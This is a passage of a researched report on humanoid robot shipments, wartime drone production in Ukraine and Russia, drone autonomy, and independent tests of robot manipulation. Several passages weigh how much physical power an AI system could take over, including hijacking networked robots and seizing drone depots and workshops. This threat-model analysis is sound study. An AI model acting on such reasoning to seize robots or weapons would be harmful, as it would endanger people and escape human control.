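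One piece of evidence goes against this. According to TechRepublic, Smart Analytics Global describes Unitree's customers as being in performance, research and education, and contrasts them with AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers. If its "commercial" category really excludes performances, then performance, research and education together accounted for fewer than 5,800 robots, whereas Counterpoint counts more than 13,000 in its two nearest categories. The two firms roughly agree on the total, so a difference that large is very unlikely to be accidental.

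IDC's data also favour Counterpoint's picture. Koetsier reports that about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. The remaining 31% or so went to factories, shops, logistics and tourism, compared with almost 37% for service, manufacturing and logistics in Counterpoint's breakdown. Those three sectors had a similar share of sales revenue in 2025, 38%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

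So even if 70% of the robots are in industry and commerce, fewer than one in five of all the robots may work in a factory or a warehouse. That share of Counterpoint's total is about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months. By comparison, factories installed around 300,000 industrial robots every six months in 2025, on average.

Even the 4,000 may overstate current factory work. IT之家 reports that in December Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said manufacturing and warehouse deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage and that he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of installations in 2027, which would require a very fast change.

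The growth in the third quarter came mainly from robots that deal with the public. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and Galbot's automated pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan have moved from a trial to daily operation. UBTECH's share rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, tours and exhibitions. The company accounts for more than half of the third quarter's increase over an average quarter in the first half. Some of these jobs, such as fetching medicines from a shelf, involve handling objects, but greeting visitors mostly doesn't. An AI would gain little physical power from a robot that can only greet people.

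The robots in data centres and laboratories might matter for more than their present work. Operators use them to record movements that other robots can learn from, which could help improve the software for all humanoids.

### Company targets and deliveries

Makers' targets have been a poor guide to deliveries. In July 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Tesla would produce useful humanoids in low volume for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high volume for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he told investors that the internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He doubted Tesla would reach that number but expected several thousand.

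Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped 150 humanoid robots in 2025. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of installations, or almost 800 robots, according to Bug's Croatian report *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). The difference may be due to robots that Tesla keeps in its own factories, which count as installations but not as shipments to customers. Both estimates are far below several thousand.

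Tesla planned to start mass production of its third-generation Optimus in 2026. It was not among IDC's ten largest shippers in the first half of that year, when tenth-placed Figure shipped only dozens of robots, or in Counterpoint's top five for the third quarter. These rankings could again leave out robots that Tesla uses itself, and they would not yet include robots from a production line that started late in the year.

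Counterpoint described both Tesla and Figure as having aggressive plans for production lines where robots would do some of the work. Caixin Global reported that investors have valued Figure at $39 billion. That is more than 50 times IDC's estimate of worldwide revenue from humanoid sales in the first half of 2026, and it reflects hopes for later models much more than current output.

AgiBot makes far more robots but will probably also miss its target. In July it expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 units in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, it shipped about 9,700 in the first half and about 4,600 in the third quarter. To reach the lower end of its target, it would have to ship more than 25,000 in the fourth quarter. At its third-quarter pace, it would ship about 19,000 in the year.

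UBTECH may do better. It raised its 2026 target for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It had shipped about 4,200 humanoids of all kinds by the end of September, though that total includes its new reception robots. It sold 1,079 humanoids in 2025 and could build more than 6,000 a year by the end of that year, so demand had limited its sales more than factory capacity had.

Musk's promises have been too high, but outside analysts' forecasts for China have been too low. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It then doubled the forecast to 28,000 and raised it to 50,000 in June, as Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports. Chinese customers had bought more than 19,000 by the end of June, according to IDC.

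### American import restrictions

In late July 2026 the United States barred imports of some Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots and related parts, citing national security and cybersecurity, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (2026). TechRepublic describes a broader rule, under which new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" generally can't get the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorisation that radio equipment needs before anyone can import or sell it. The rule doesn't affect models the FCC had already authorised, and it allows for conditional approvals.

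The cybersecurity concern is presumably that a foreign maker, or someone who had hacked it, could send commands to a robot inside an American building. An AI could do the same. The restrictions would limit that risk only for new foreign models, not for robots already in use or American ones with similar network connections.

The immediate loss to Chinese makers looks modest. The Alliance estimates that in 2025 they sold about 30% of their humanoids abroad, and that about 30% of those went to North America. That is roughly 1,800 robots, or 9% of their output. The North American share is probably lower now, since IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that less than a fifth of Chinese-made humanoids went abroad. Some companies depend more on exports. AgiBot sold half of its 2025 output abroad, and Unitree sold 39%. Even so, Unitree's total revenue, which includes its quadrupeds, grew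 by 70% in the third quarter, compared with 56% over the first nine months.

The effect on the United States could be larger. American makers shipped only a few hundred humanoids in 2025, so Chinese exports to North America that year were probably several times larger than American output. If new Chinese models are kept out, the number of humanoids in the United States will depend mainly on older Chinese machines and on how soon Tesla, Figure and other American companies can produce in volume.

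## Drone production volumes

Drones are the only armed robots that anyone makes in the millions. Ukraine's armed forces alone received about 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, while makers worldwide shipped at most 20,000 humanoid robots that year. Most FPV attack drones are small quadcopters that carry an explosive charge into the target. Long-range attack drones look more like small aeroplanes and can fly hundreds of kilometres. Most of Russia's long-range attack drones are versions of the Iranian Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran.

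Ukrainian officials supply most of the production figures, including those for Russia. They have reasons to quote high numbers for both countries, since these help Ukraine attract foreign money for its drone industry and obtain air defences against Russian drones. They also switch between output, deliveries, capacity and plans, often without saying which they mean.

### Ukraine

Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 drones in 2022 and imported 530,000, 97% of them from China, according to Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a supply-chain study that draws on customs records and conversations with 30 Ukrainian manufacturers. Georgetown Security Studies Review, using Ukrainian media reports, puts small-drone production at 600,000 in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. Kyiv Post puts monthly output at 20,000 in summer 2024 and above 200,000 a year later. The 20,000 figure conflicts with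 the 2024 total, which requires an average of 183,000 a month, so it probably covers only some types or makers.

The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's 2025 output at 4.5 million FPV drones. According to Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to contract for the same number, so the output figure may originally have been a target. Zadorozhnyy's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reports that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, expected the armed forces to have received 3 million by the end of the year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. Deliveries are the firmest of these numbers because the state pays for most of them, but they leave out drones bought by charities and local authorities.

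The Snake Island Institute had already mentioned 10 million drones a year as the reported capacity of Ukraine's industry. In June 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky gave the same figure as the expected total for the year, according to *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Костенко, 2026). By 15 July he was describing it as current production and said 20 million would follow, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

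| Year | Number | What it counts | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | Estimated output, all drones | Snake Island Institute |
| 2023 | 600,000 | Output, small drones | Georgetown Security Studies Review |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Output, small drones | Georgetown Security Studies Review |
| 2024 | About 1.2 million | FPVs delivered | Defence minister (implied) |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPVs delivered | Defence minister |
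| 2025 | 4.5 million | FPV output, possibly a target | Australian Army Research Centre |
| 2026 | 10 million | All drones, expected total | President |

Other officials have given lower figures for 2026. In January a deputy defence minister planned for more than 7 million drones of all kinds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). The same month, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year. Capacity is a poor guide to output in Ukraine, where the whole arms industry produced $12 billion of weapons in 2025 but could have produced $35 billion, according to NV's *За год в Украине кодифицировали более 500 новых образцов БПЛА* (2026). The gap is mostly due to a shortage of money. In October 2025 Shmyhal said that Ukraine could make 20 million drones in 2026 if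 partners helped to pay (Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine could produce 20 million drones in 2026, says Defense Minister*).

Ukraine's drone orders and deliveries have risen sharply. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is wrong. The ministry was describing deliveries, which had risen to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, an increase of almost 270%. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reports that FPV contracts signed by October already exceeded the 2025 total by 54%. If the 2025 contracts roughly matched the 2.4 million FPVs that the ministry's procurement agency supplied that year, the 2026 contracts come to about 3.7 million, or about 6.9 million if the 2025 contracts reached the 4.5 million target.

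The number of flights offers another check on production figures. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, reported nearly 357,000 drone missions in April 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* (2026). That is a rate of 4.3 million a year, and some of those missions used drones that came back. If Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, more than half must go into storage or training, fail before take-off, or fly unlogged missions. All of that happens, but 10 million still looks high. For 2026, 5 to 10 million seems the safest estimate.

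### Russia

Syrskyi also said, citing military intelligence, that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. This is a Ukrainian account of a Russian target, so it is weak evidence of output. Shmyhal said in 2025 that Ukraine needed 400,000 uncrewed machines a month to compete with Russia. In January 2026 Syrskyi judged that the two countries were level in production of drones other than Shaheds, according to Trud's *Мащабно производство*, a Bulgarian report of a Business Insider story. Together these remarks suggest that Russia made several million FPVs in 2025.

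Long-range drones are produced in much smaller numbers. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR), put Russia's state order at about 12,000 Shahed-type drones in 2024 and more than 100,000 in 2026 (LB.ua's *Росія замовила понад 100 тисяч "Шахедів" на 2026 рік* (2026)). The 2026 order includes the Gerbera, a cheap foam-and-plywood drone that serves mainly as a decoy, so orders for attack drones probably grew less than the totals did.

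NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) gives HUR's estimate of total output for October as about 10,000 long-range drones a month, including 4,000 jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 propeller-driven Geran-2s. Most of the rest are decoys and reconnaissance craft. The earlier figures in the table are from UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026).

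| Month in 2026 | Jet-powered | Geran-2 | Total attack drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Not given | Not given | 5,500 |
| August | 3,000 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| October | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

If the March figure covers the same types, the total rose by only 9% in seven months. Russia mostly replaced slow models with fast ones. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, the country went from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month in about two and a half years.

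Launch counts support the jet drone figures, because Ukraine's air defences can count the drones that arrive. They recorded 180 jet drones in all of 2025, according to UNN. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) covers a speech in which Zelensky gave a count of more than 2,730 for September 2026. Russia can't fire that many each month for long unless it makes about as many.

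Russia's plans deserve less trust. In January Syrskyi said Russia was making 404 Shaheds "of various types" a day and intended to reach 1,000. The October total, including decoys, averages about 330 a day.

### China and the United States

Denain and Rivière estimate worldwide production of civilian and military drones at 16 million in 2025. If Ukraine and Russia each made about 4 million, everyone else made about 8 million, most of them probably Chinese camera drones. The true total could be higher, because Denain and Rivière put FPV output at "over 2 million" a year, well below the Ukrainian deliveries alone.

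Almost all of the 530,000 drones Ukraine imported in 2022 came from China, and many were ordinary civilian quadcopters made by DJI. Since then China has sold Ukraine and Russia fewer finished drones and more parts. Its factories now make motors and batteries for millions of foreign weapons a year on top of civilian production, and could presumably do the same for China's own army.

The Pentagon ordered a further 1,320 F10 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones under Drone Dominance, a programme to equip the US military with affordable drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). At the rate Zelensky claims, Ukraine makes that many drones in about 70 minutes. The order is one part of a larger programme, so it is weak evidence of how many drones the United States could make if it had to.

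### Production without purpose-built factories

An FPV drone consists of a frame, motors with propellers, a flight controller, a camera, a radio and a battery, all of which were on sale to hobbyists before the war. A volunteer with a soldering iron could assemble one on a kitchen table. Capacity could therefore grow by adding workspaces, without waiting for a production line, because the specialised manufacturing of the parts had already happened elsewhere, mostly in China.

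The Ukrainian state then made it easy to buy from such workshops. According to the Snake Island Institute, towns in 2023 could return between 10% and 100% of local income tax receipts to the military units registered there, and the units spent the money directly with drone makers. Parliament dropped value added tax and customs duty on imported drones and parts. Direct grants were much smaller, with Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, giving out $2.3 million by the end of 2023. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, counts 41 new companies in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025.

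The Snake Island Institute's customs data show $17.6 million of drone component imports in 2023, which is less than $30 for each of the 600,000 drones that Ukraine supposedly made. Either most of the parts entered the country in some other way, such as private parcels, or Ukraine made fewer drones that year than officially claimed.

Some workshops have since become large factories. The Ukrainian maker General Cherry produces more than 100,000 drones a month, according to a report by the news site Militarnyi cited in Dagens.com's *Zelensky* (2026). If that is right, its yearly output matches the number of FPVs the whole army received in 2024.

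Russia concentrates production of its long-range drones in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, where, according to NV, the state has expanded automated assembly lines and plants that mould airframes from carbon composite. Such a site is easier to find and bomb than hundreds of workshops, but probably needs fewer people per drone.

### What a drone costs

In its 2025 plan, the Ukrainian ministry set aside a little over 110 billion hryvnias for drones and aimed to contract for 4.5 million FPVs. That comes to about 24,000 hryvnias per FPV, or roughly $560 at the January 2026 exchange rate, and less if some of the money went to other types of drone. The average humanoid sold in the first half of 2026 cost $29,600, according to IDC, or about as much as 50 FPVs.

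At $560 each, an extra 10 million drones a year would cost about $5.6 billion. The European Commission plans to provide roughly €6 billion for drones, according to Origo's *Ukrajna duplájára növeli a dróngyártást, az EU is beszáll az üzletbe* (2026), so Zelensky's 20 million is at least financially feasible. But Ukraine would need the money every year, and it also wants more expensive drones.

Estimates of a Shahed's price range from $20,000 to $70,000, according to Trud. At those prices, Russia's October output of 6,000 attack drones a month would cost between $1.4 billion and $5 billion a year. Zelensky, citing Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained, said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target). Spending that much would mean much higher output, much more expensive drones,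 or both.

### Dependence on Chinese parts

Ukrainian companies now assemble nearly all the main components of their aerial drones at home. Many of the materials and smaller parts inside those components still come from abroad. Snake Island Institute lists what Ukraine does not make on an industrial scale:

| Part or material | Use in a drone | Position in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets (neodymium) | Motors | No industrial production; China dominates supply |
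| Lithium salts | Batteries | Imported, with China holding most of the leverage |
| Surface-mounted electronic parts | Circuit boards | No domestic production |
| Optical fibre | Control cable that jamming can't block | No industrial production; much comes from China |
| Carbon fibre and fibreglass | Frames | No industrial production |

Optical fibre has become important because many FPV drones now unroll a hair-thin cable of it behind them. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming has no effect.

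China has used this position. DJI stopped direct sales to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, and the price of its Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 within months. Later export restrictions on parts forced Ukrainian makers to find other routes and pay three times as much for some components. Production grew anyway, which suggests that parts still get through. Origo reports that Ukraine is allowed to spend part of an EU loan on Chinese drone parts, so the dependence also continues with Western approval.

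Advanced chips are the main exception to drone makers' reliance on Chinese parts. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, examines 705 components relevant to AI in Russian uncrewed systems. American companies supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, and Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all the components. Many of the components are ordinary commercial electronics, so their sale is hard to control. A government trying to limit the number of drones would have the most leverage through Chinese magnets and batteries, while limits on how well drones fly themselves would depend more on American chip designers.

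### Large output, small stocks

An FPV attack drone usually flies once, so few are on hand at any time. If Ukraine made 9 million FPVs a year and used each one, on average, a month after it left the workshop, output times working life would give:

9 million × 1/12 = 750,000 drones on hand

By the same rule, today's rate of industrial robot installations would sustain a fleet of about 7.2 million robots. In this example, annual FPV drone output is 15 times annual robot installations, but the FPV fleet would be almost ten times smaller than the robot fleet.

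Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, estimates that Russia has about 6,200 Geran long-range drones in reserve. Russia makes about 6,000 attack drones a month. Dividing the reserve by monthly output gives an average of just over a month between production and launch. If the factories stopped, Russia could keep up its present rate of fire for about that long.

In wartime, an army's drone power depends mainly on production. An AI system that seized every drone in a country's depots would have a few weeks' supply at wartime rates of use, and to keep that power it would also have to control the workshops, the parts and the assembly workers. In peacetime a country can stockpile drones, and two years of output at 10 million a year would give it 20 million. Stored drones lose value quickly, though, because a drone with last year's radio may not reach its target. Novyny.LIVE reports that makers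 must build in rapid upgrades against jamming and new radio frequencies.

### How many fly without a pilot

Long-range attack drones mostly fly themselves already. The crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone follows its route using satellite and inertial navigation. This takes little intelligence because the target is usually a building. UNN reports that some newer jet models can be controlled in flight over an online link. Russia's 10,000 long-range drones a month would be less than 2% of its total drone production if it meets its FPV production target.

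In terminal guidance, software takes over the last part of an FPV drone's flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone locks on and steers itself to impact even if jamming cuts the link. The firmest figure for how common this is dates from 2024. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted for that year, only about 10,000, or 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) summarises the source of this figure, a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar.

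The share has grown since then, but nobody has given a reliable figure for it. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use on FPVs to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* also describes large-scale use. The quantities in known contracts are small by comparison. Finance.ua's *Україна вироблятиме 20 млн дронів на рік* reports that Germany is paying for 50,000 Ukrainian FPVs with software from the American company Auterion that follows and hits moving targets in the final stage. That is 0.5% of the 10 million drones Zelensky claims for the year.

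Interceptors, small drones that ram incoming Shaheds, are further behind in using AI. Ukraine was making more than 1,500 of them a day at the start of 2026 (UNN, *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily*, 2026). In June, Varenikova (2026) reported in the *New York Times* only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since the previous November.

Full autonomy, in which a drone finds, chooses and attacks a target with no human decision, is rarer still. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI typically takes over particular functions, such as tracking, rather than the whole process. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described battlefield AI in March 2026 as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. A developer for Ukraine's National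 Guard told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already have the capability but rarely use it. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months. Developers have an interest in sounding close to success, but his account agrees with the others that the drones exist and that armies still lack software they trust.

Software would also make each drone more effective. Bondar found that AI-guided systems often need one or two drones per target, while piloted ones need eight or nine. At that ratio, a million guided drones could hit as many targets as at least 4 million piloted ones. An AI that could pilot well would get this gain only from drones with suitable processors or a link it could use, and most FPVs have neither a powerful chip nor an internet connection.

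### The people behind each drone

Drones without pilots still need people to assemble them, drive them to the launch site, attach the explosive charge, connect a charged battery and set them up for take-off. Varenikova describes a possible next step in which interceptors launch automatically when radar detects an attack, but someone would still have to load them.

The 357,000 missions Syrskyi reported for April come to about 12,000 a day. If each crew had three people and flew ten missions a day, Ukraine would need 1,200 crews, or 3,600 people, in the field at any one time. These crew numbers are only illustrative, and the real total is probably much higher because crews rest, move and wait for targets. According to the same report, Ukrainian drones "suppressed" more than 7,700 Russian pilot positions that month. Some positions may have been counted more than once, but the figure suggests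 that Russia also had thousands of crews.

Ground robots are starting to take over some of the work of supplying troops. Ukraine's forces received nearly 15,000 of them in 2025, according to Zadorozhnyy, about as many as the humanoids shipped worldwide that year. Syrskyi says that these robots now handle more than 60% of transport to the troops. If the claim is accurate, supply has become less dependent on human drivers faster than flying has become less dependent on human pilots. People still load the vehicles and usually steer them remotely.

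## Controlled tests of robot hands and manipulation

People still load the ground robots that supply Ukraine's troops, partly because robots are bad at picking up awkward objects and placing them correctly. Most maintenance, such as replacing a pump or rewiring a control panel, involves the same kind of handling.

### Human hands and robot hands

A human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways, and most healthy adults can squeeze with a force of roughly 25 to 50 kilograms. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites research from the 1970s that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some receptors detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip in time. Sensors in the muscles register how hard the person is pushing or pulling.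 People also guess how heavy an object is from what it seems to be made of, and quickly adjust if they guess wrong.

Roland Johansson, a Swedish touch researcher, filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

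Most robots have a simple hand, the parallel-jaw gripper, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Its two stiff fingers can only move together and apart, though the arm can move in another five to seven ways. Many warehouses use suction cups instead. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

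| | Human hand | Parallel-jaw gripper | Robot hand with jointed fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent movements | More than 20 | 1 | Varies, sometimes close to human |
| Touch sensing | About 17,000 receptors | Usually none in recent tests | Far below human level |
| Strength | 25–50 kg squeeze | Enough for factory work | Too weak for most factory work |
| Durability | Decades, with self-repair | Proven in factories | Too short-lived for most factory work |

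The robots in recent tests rely mainly on cameras, usually including one on the wrist. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten robots that researchers can control over the internet to test their software. The team left out force sensors for simplicity. The robots had to run day and night, and one industrial arm, the UR5, was extremely durable, while two much cheaper models broke down far more often.

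### How a robot learns to handle objects

Engineers used to write out a robot's movements by hand or train a separate program for each task. The companies attempting the hardest tasks now begin with a robot foundation model, as Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, describe. Training usually has three or four stages:

1. Pretraining gives the model general knowledge. The most common kind, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, starts from a model that already connects pictures with words, and developers then train it on recordings of many robots at work. Some companies start from models that generate video, or from simulated robots.
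2. A person demonstrates the new task by teleoperation, often a hundred times or more. The operator may move a second copy of the arm, which the robot imitates, or use a virtual-reality headset. A computer records the camera images and the position of every joint.
3. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on these recordings until the model can predict the operator's next movement from the images and a written instruction. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, each prediction is a list of eight target positions.
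4. Sometimes developers add reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task itself, in reality or in simulation, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This can take a robot beyond what the demonstrator managed, which copying alone rarely does.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned foundation model with single-task models in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly every task.

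Demonstrations take human time, but sometimes only hours per task. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks in one of its showcases. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in simulated housework. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), its organisers provide 200 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks, about 1,950 hours in total, or nearly 20 hours per task.

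### Epoch AI's task ratings

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on Epoch AI's five-grade scale, judging by whichever robot did each task best. The lowest grade, "early research stage", means that robots have shown only fragments of the task. Above it come "significant limits in lab" and "validated in lab", and then two grades for real-world use. Six of the tasks depend mostly on skilled handling:

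| Task | Grade | Best evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% success with four rigid connectors, 27 seconds each, but not inside a case |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | A robot unlocked a door and a lockbox, about five times slower than a person |
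| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | 95% accuracy over an hour, about four times slower than a worker |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Separate skills, such as grilling meat that a person had already cut |

None of these tasks had got beyond the laboratory by Epoch's standards, although robots were already picking varied goods in warehouses.

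Most of the evidence comes from companies' own videos, which are often short, edited or sped up. The hour-long package-sorting video was unusual because it had no cuts. Results from long tests also need careful reading. The American company DYNA Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin. Unless the fold was elaborate, the comparison seems to overstate the robot's speed relative to a person's.

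Success rates were lower on more varied tasks. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed a "robot Olympics" of everyday jobs that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average on the tasks they attempted. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built a robot that threaded shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success but took about five times as long as a person. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% on a messier version after 3,000.

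Success rates like these fall quickly when a job has many steps. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time.

Speed is a smaller problem because robots can work much longer hours than people. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot working four times the hours of a full-time employee would do a third more work in a year than the employee if it were three times slower, and 40% as much if it were ten times slower.

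### Why transfer is the main shortfall

Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new tasks and places the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that developers fine-tuned for one task in one place. In the demonstration with keys and locks, for example, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. A locksmith's robot would have to handle locks it had never seen.

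The lack of transfer also determines how much human labour it takes to train robots. If an AI system needed robots to do 10,000 different jobs, and each job took 20 hours of demonstrations, a hundred people working full time could record all the demonstrations in a year, which would be a minor obstacle. If robots had to learn every job again in each of 1,000 buildings, the same work would take 100,000 people a year, with more work needed whenever the equipment changed.

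Laundry and tidying are the best examples of transfer so far. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes and says the model can tidy homes outside that data, though often not on the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. However, clothes and toys need little precision, since a grip that is a centimetre off usually still works.

Researchers who have measured transfer directly have often found it poor. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost test that other laboratories can rebuild. In that test, ACT, an older type of model that learns each task without broad pretraining, succeeded in 18% of 50 trials under conditions like those in its training data and in 8% of about 40 trials under new ones. Both rates are low, and with so few trials the gap could be partly due to chance.

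### Independent tests on real robots

Company demonstrations are hard to compare because each company chooses its own task. Several research groups have therefore run different models on the same robots and tasks.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked testers at seven universities to compare models in pairs. A tester chose any task, gave the same instruction to two anonymous models on the same type of arm, and recorded which one did better. The testers made 612 comparisons and, as a check, also ran all seven models on every task, for 4,284 attempts. The blind comparisons predicted the ranking from these attempts better than a standard test with a fixed list of tasks did. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to use. The system also depends on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports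 that some teams signed up as testers but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

Yakefu and colleagues measured how often AI models controlling robots succeeded at 30 tabletop tasks, chosen to be trivial for people. The best model, π0.5, succeeded about 43% of the time after being trained for each task. It stacked bowls every time, plugged in a network cable in 20% of attempts, and never managed to make a vegetable sandwich. Across all the models, success was especially low on tasks with soft objects such as towels, at 8%, and on tasks in which the scene looks the same at two different stages, at 5%. The models struggled with the second kind because they used only the current images and had no memory of what they had already done.

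The team also showed how easily testers can distort the results. A tester who wanted a model to do well learned which box positions usually led to success and kept using them. To prevent this, the team laid a reference photograph over the live camera image so that the tester could put every object in the same starting position each time.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) between 17 September and 28 October 2026. In one part of the study, operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks on the spot that the models had not been trained on. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking or tool use. The average success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that operators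 rated easiest (1 to 4 on a 10-point scale) and 0.4% on the hardest (9 and 10).

In the other part of the study, the VLA models learned 20 set tasks from 100 demonstrations each and then attempted each task 25 times. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks for each robot.

| Model | Low-cost arm (SO-101) | Research arm (Franka) | Pair of arms (YAM) | Humanoid (Unitree G1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
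| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

Fine-tuning clearly works on arms, at least for the best models. But Nguyen and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with the same robot and in the same place as the tests, so these figures measure performance after practice in familiar conditions. The contrast with the 13% ceiling is probably due partly to the lack of transfer and partly to the harder tasks that operators invented.

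Success also varied widely by task. LingBot opened a drawer in all 25 attempts with the Franka arm but never put a marker pen in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the pen away 88% of the time. Even a robot that succeeds in all 25 attempts could have a true failure rate as high as about one in nine, whereas Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists suggest that warehouse robots already succeed more than 99% of the time. Operators also had to halt two sets of trials for safety reasons, one of them after a single attempt.

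The G1 humanoid made 625 attempts at jobs such as folding a towel, carrying a box and hanging up keys, and completed none. But people had done these jobs by controlling the same robot when they recorded the demonstrations. This means the robot's body could do the work, at least with a skilled operator, and the main failure was in the software.

Several of Nguyen's co-authors helped develop MolmoAct2, one of the models they tested. It did best of the five VLA models on the improvised tasks but was not the best on any robot after fine-tuning. The operators in the improvised trials didn't know which model they were watching, so favouritism seems unlikely there.

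### Housework in simulation

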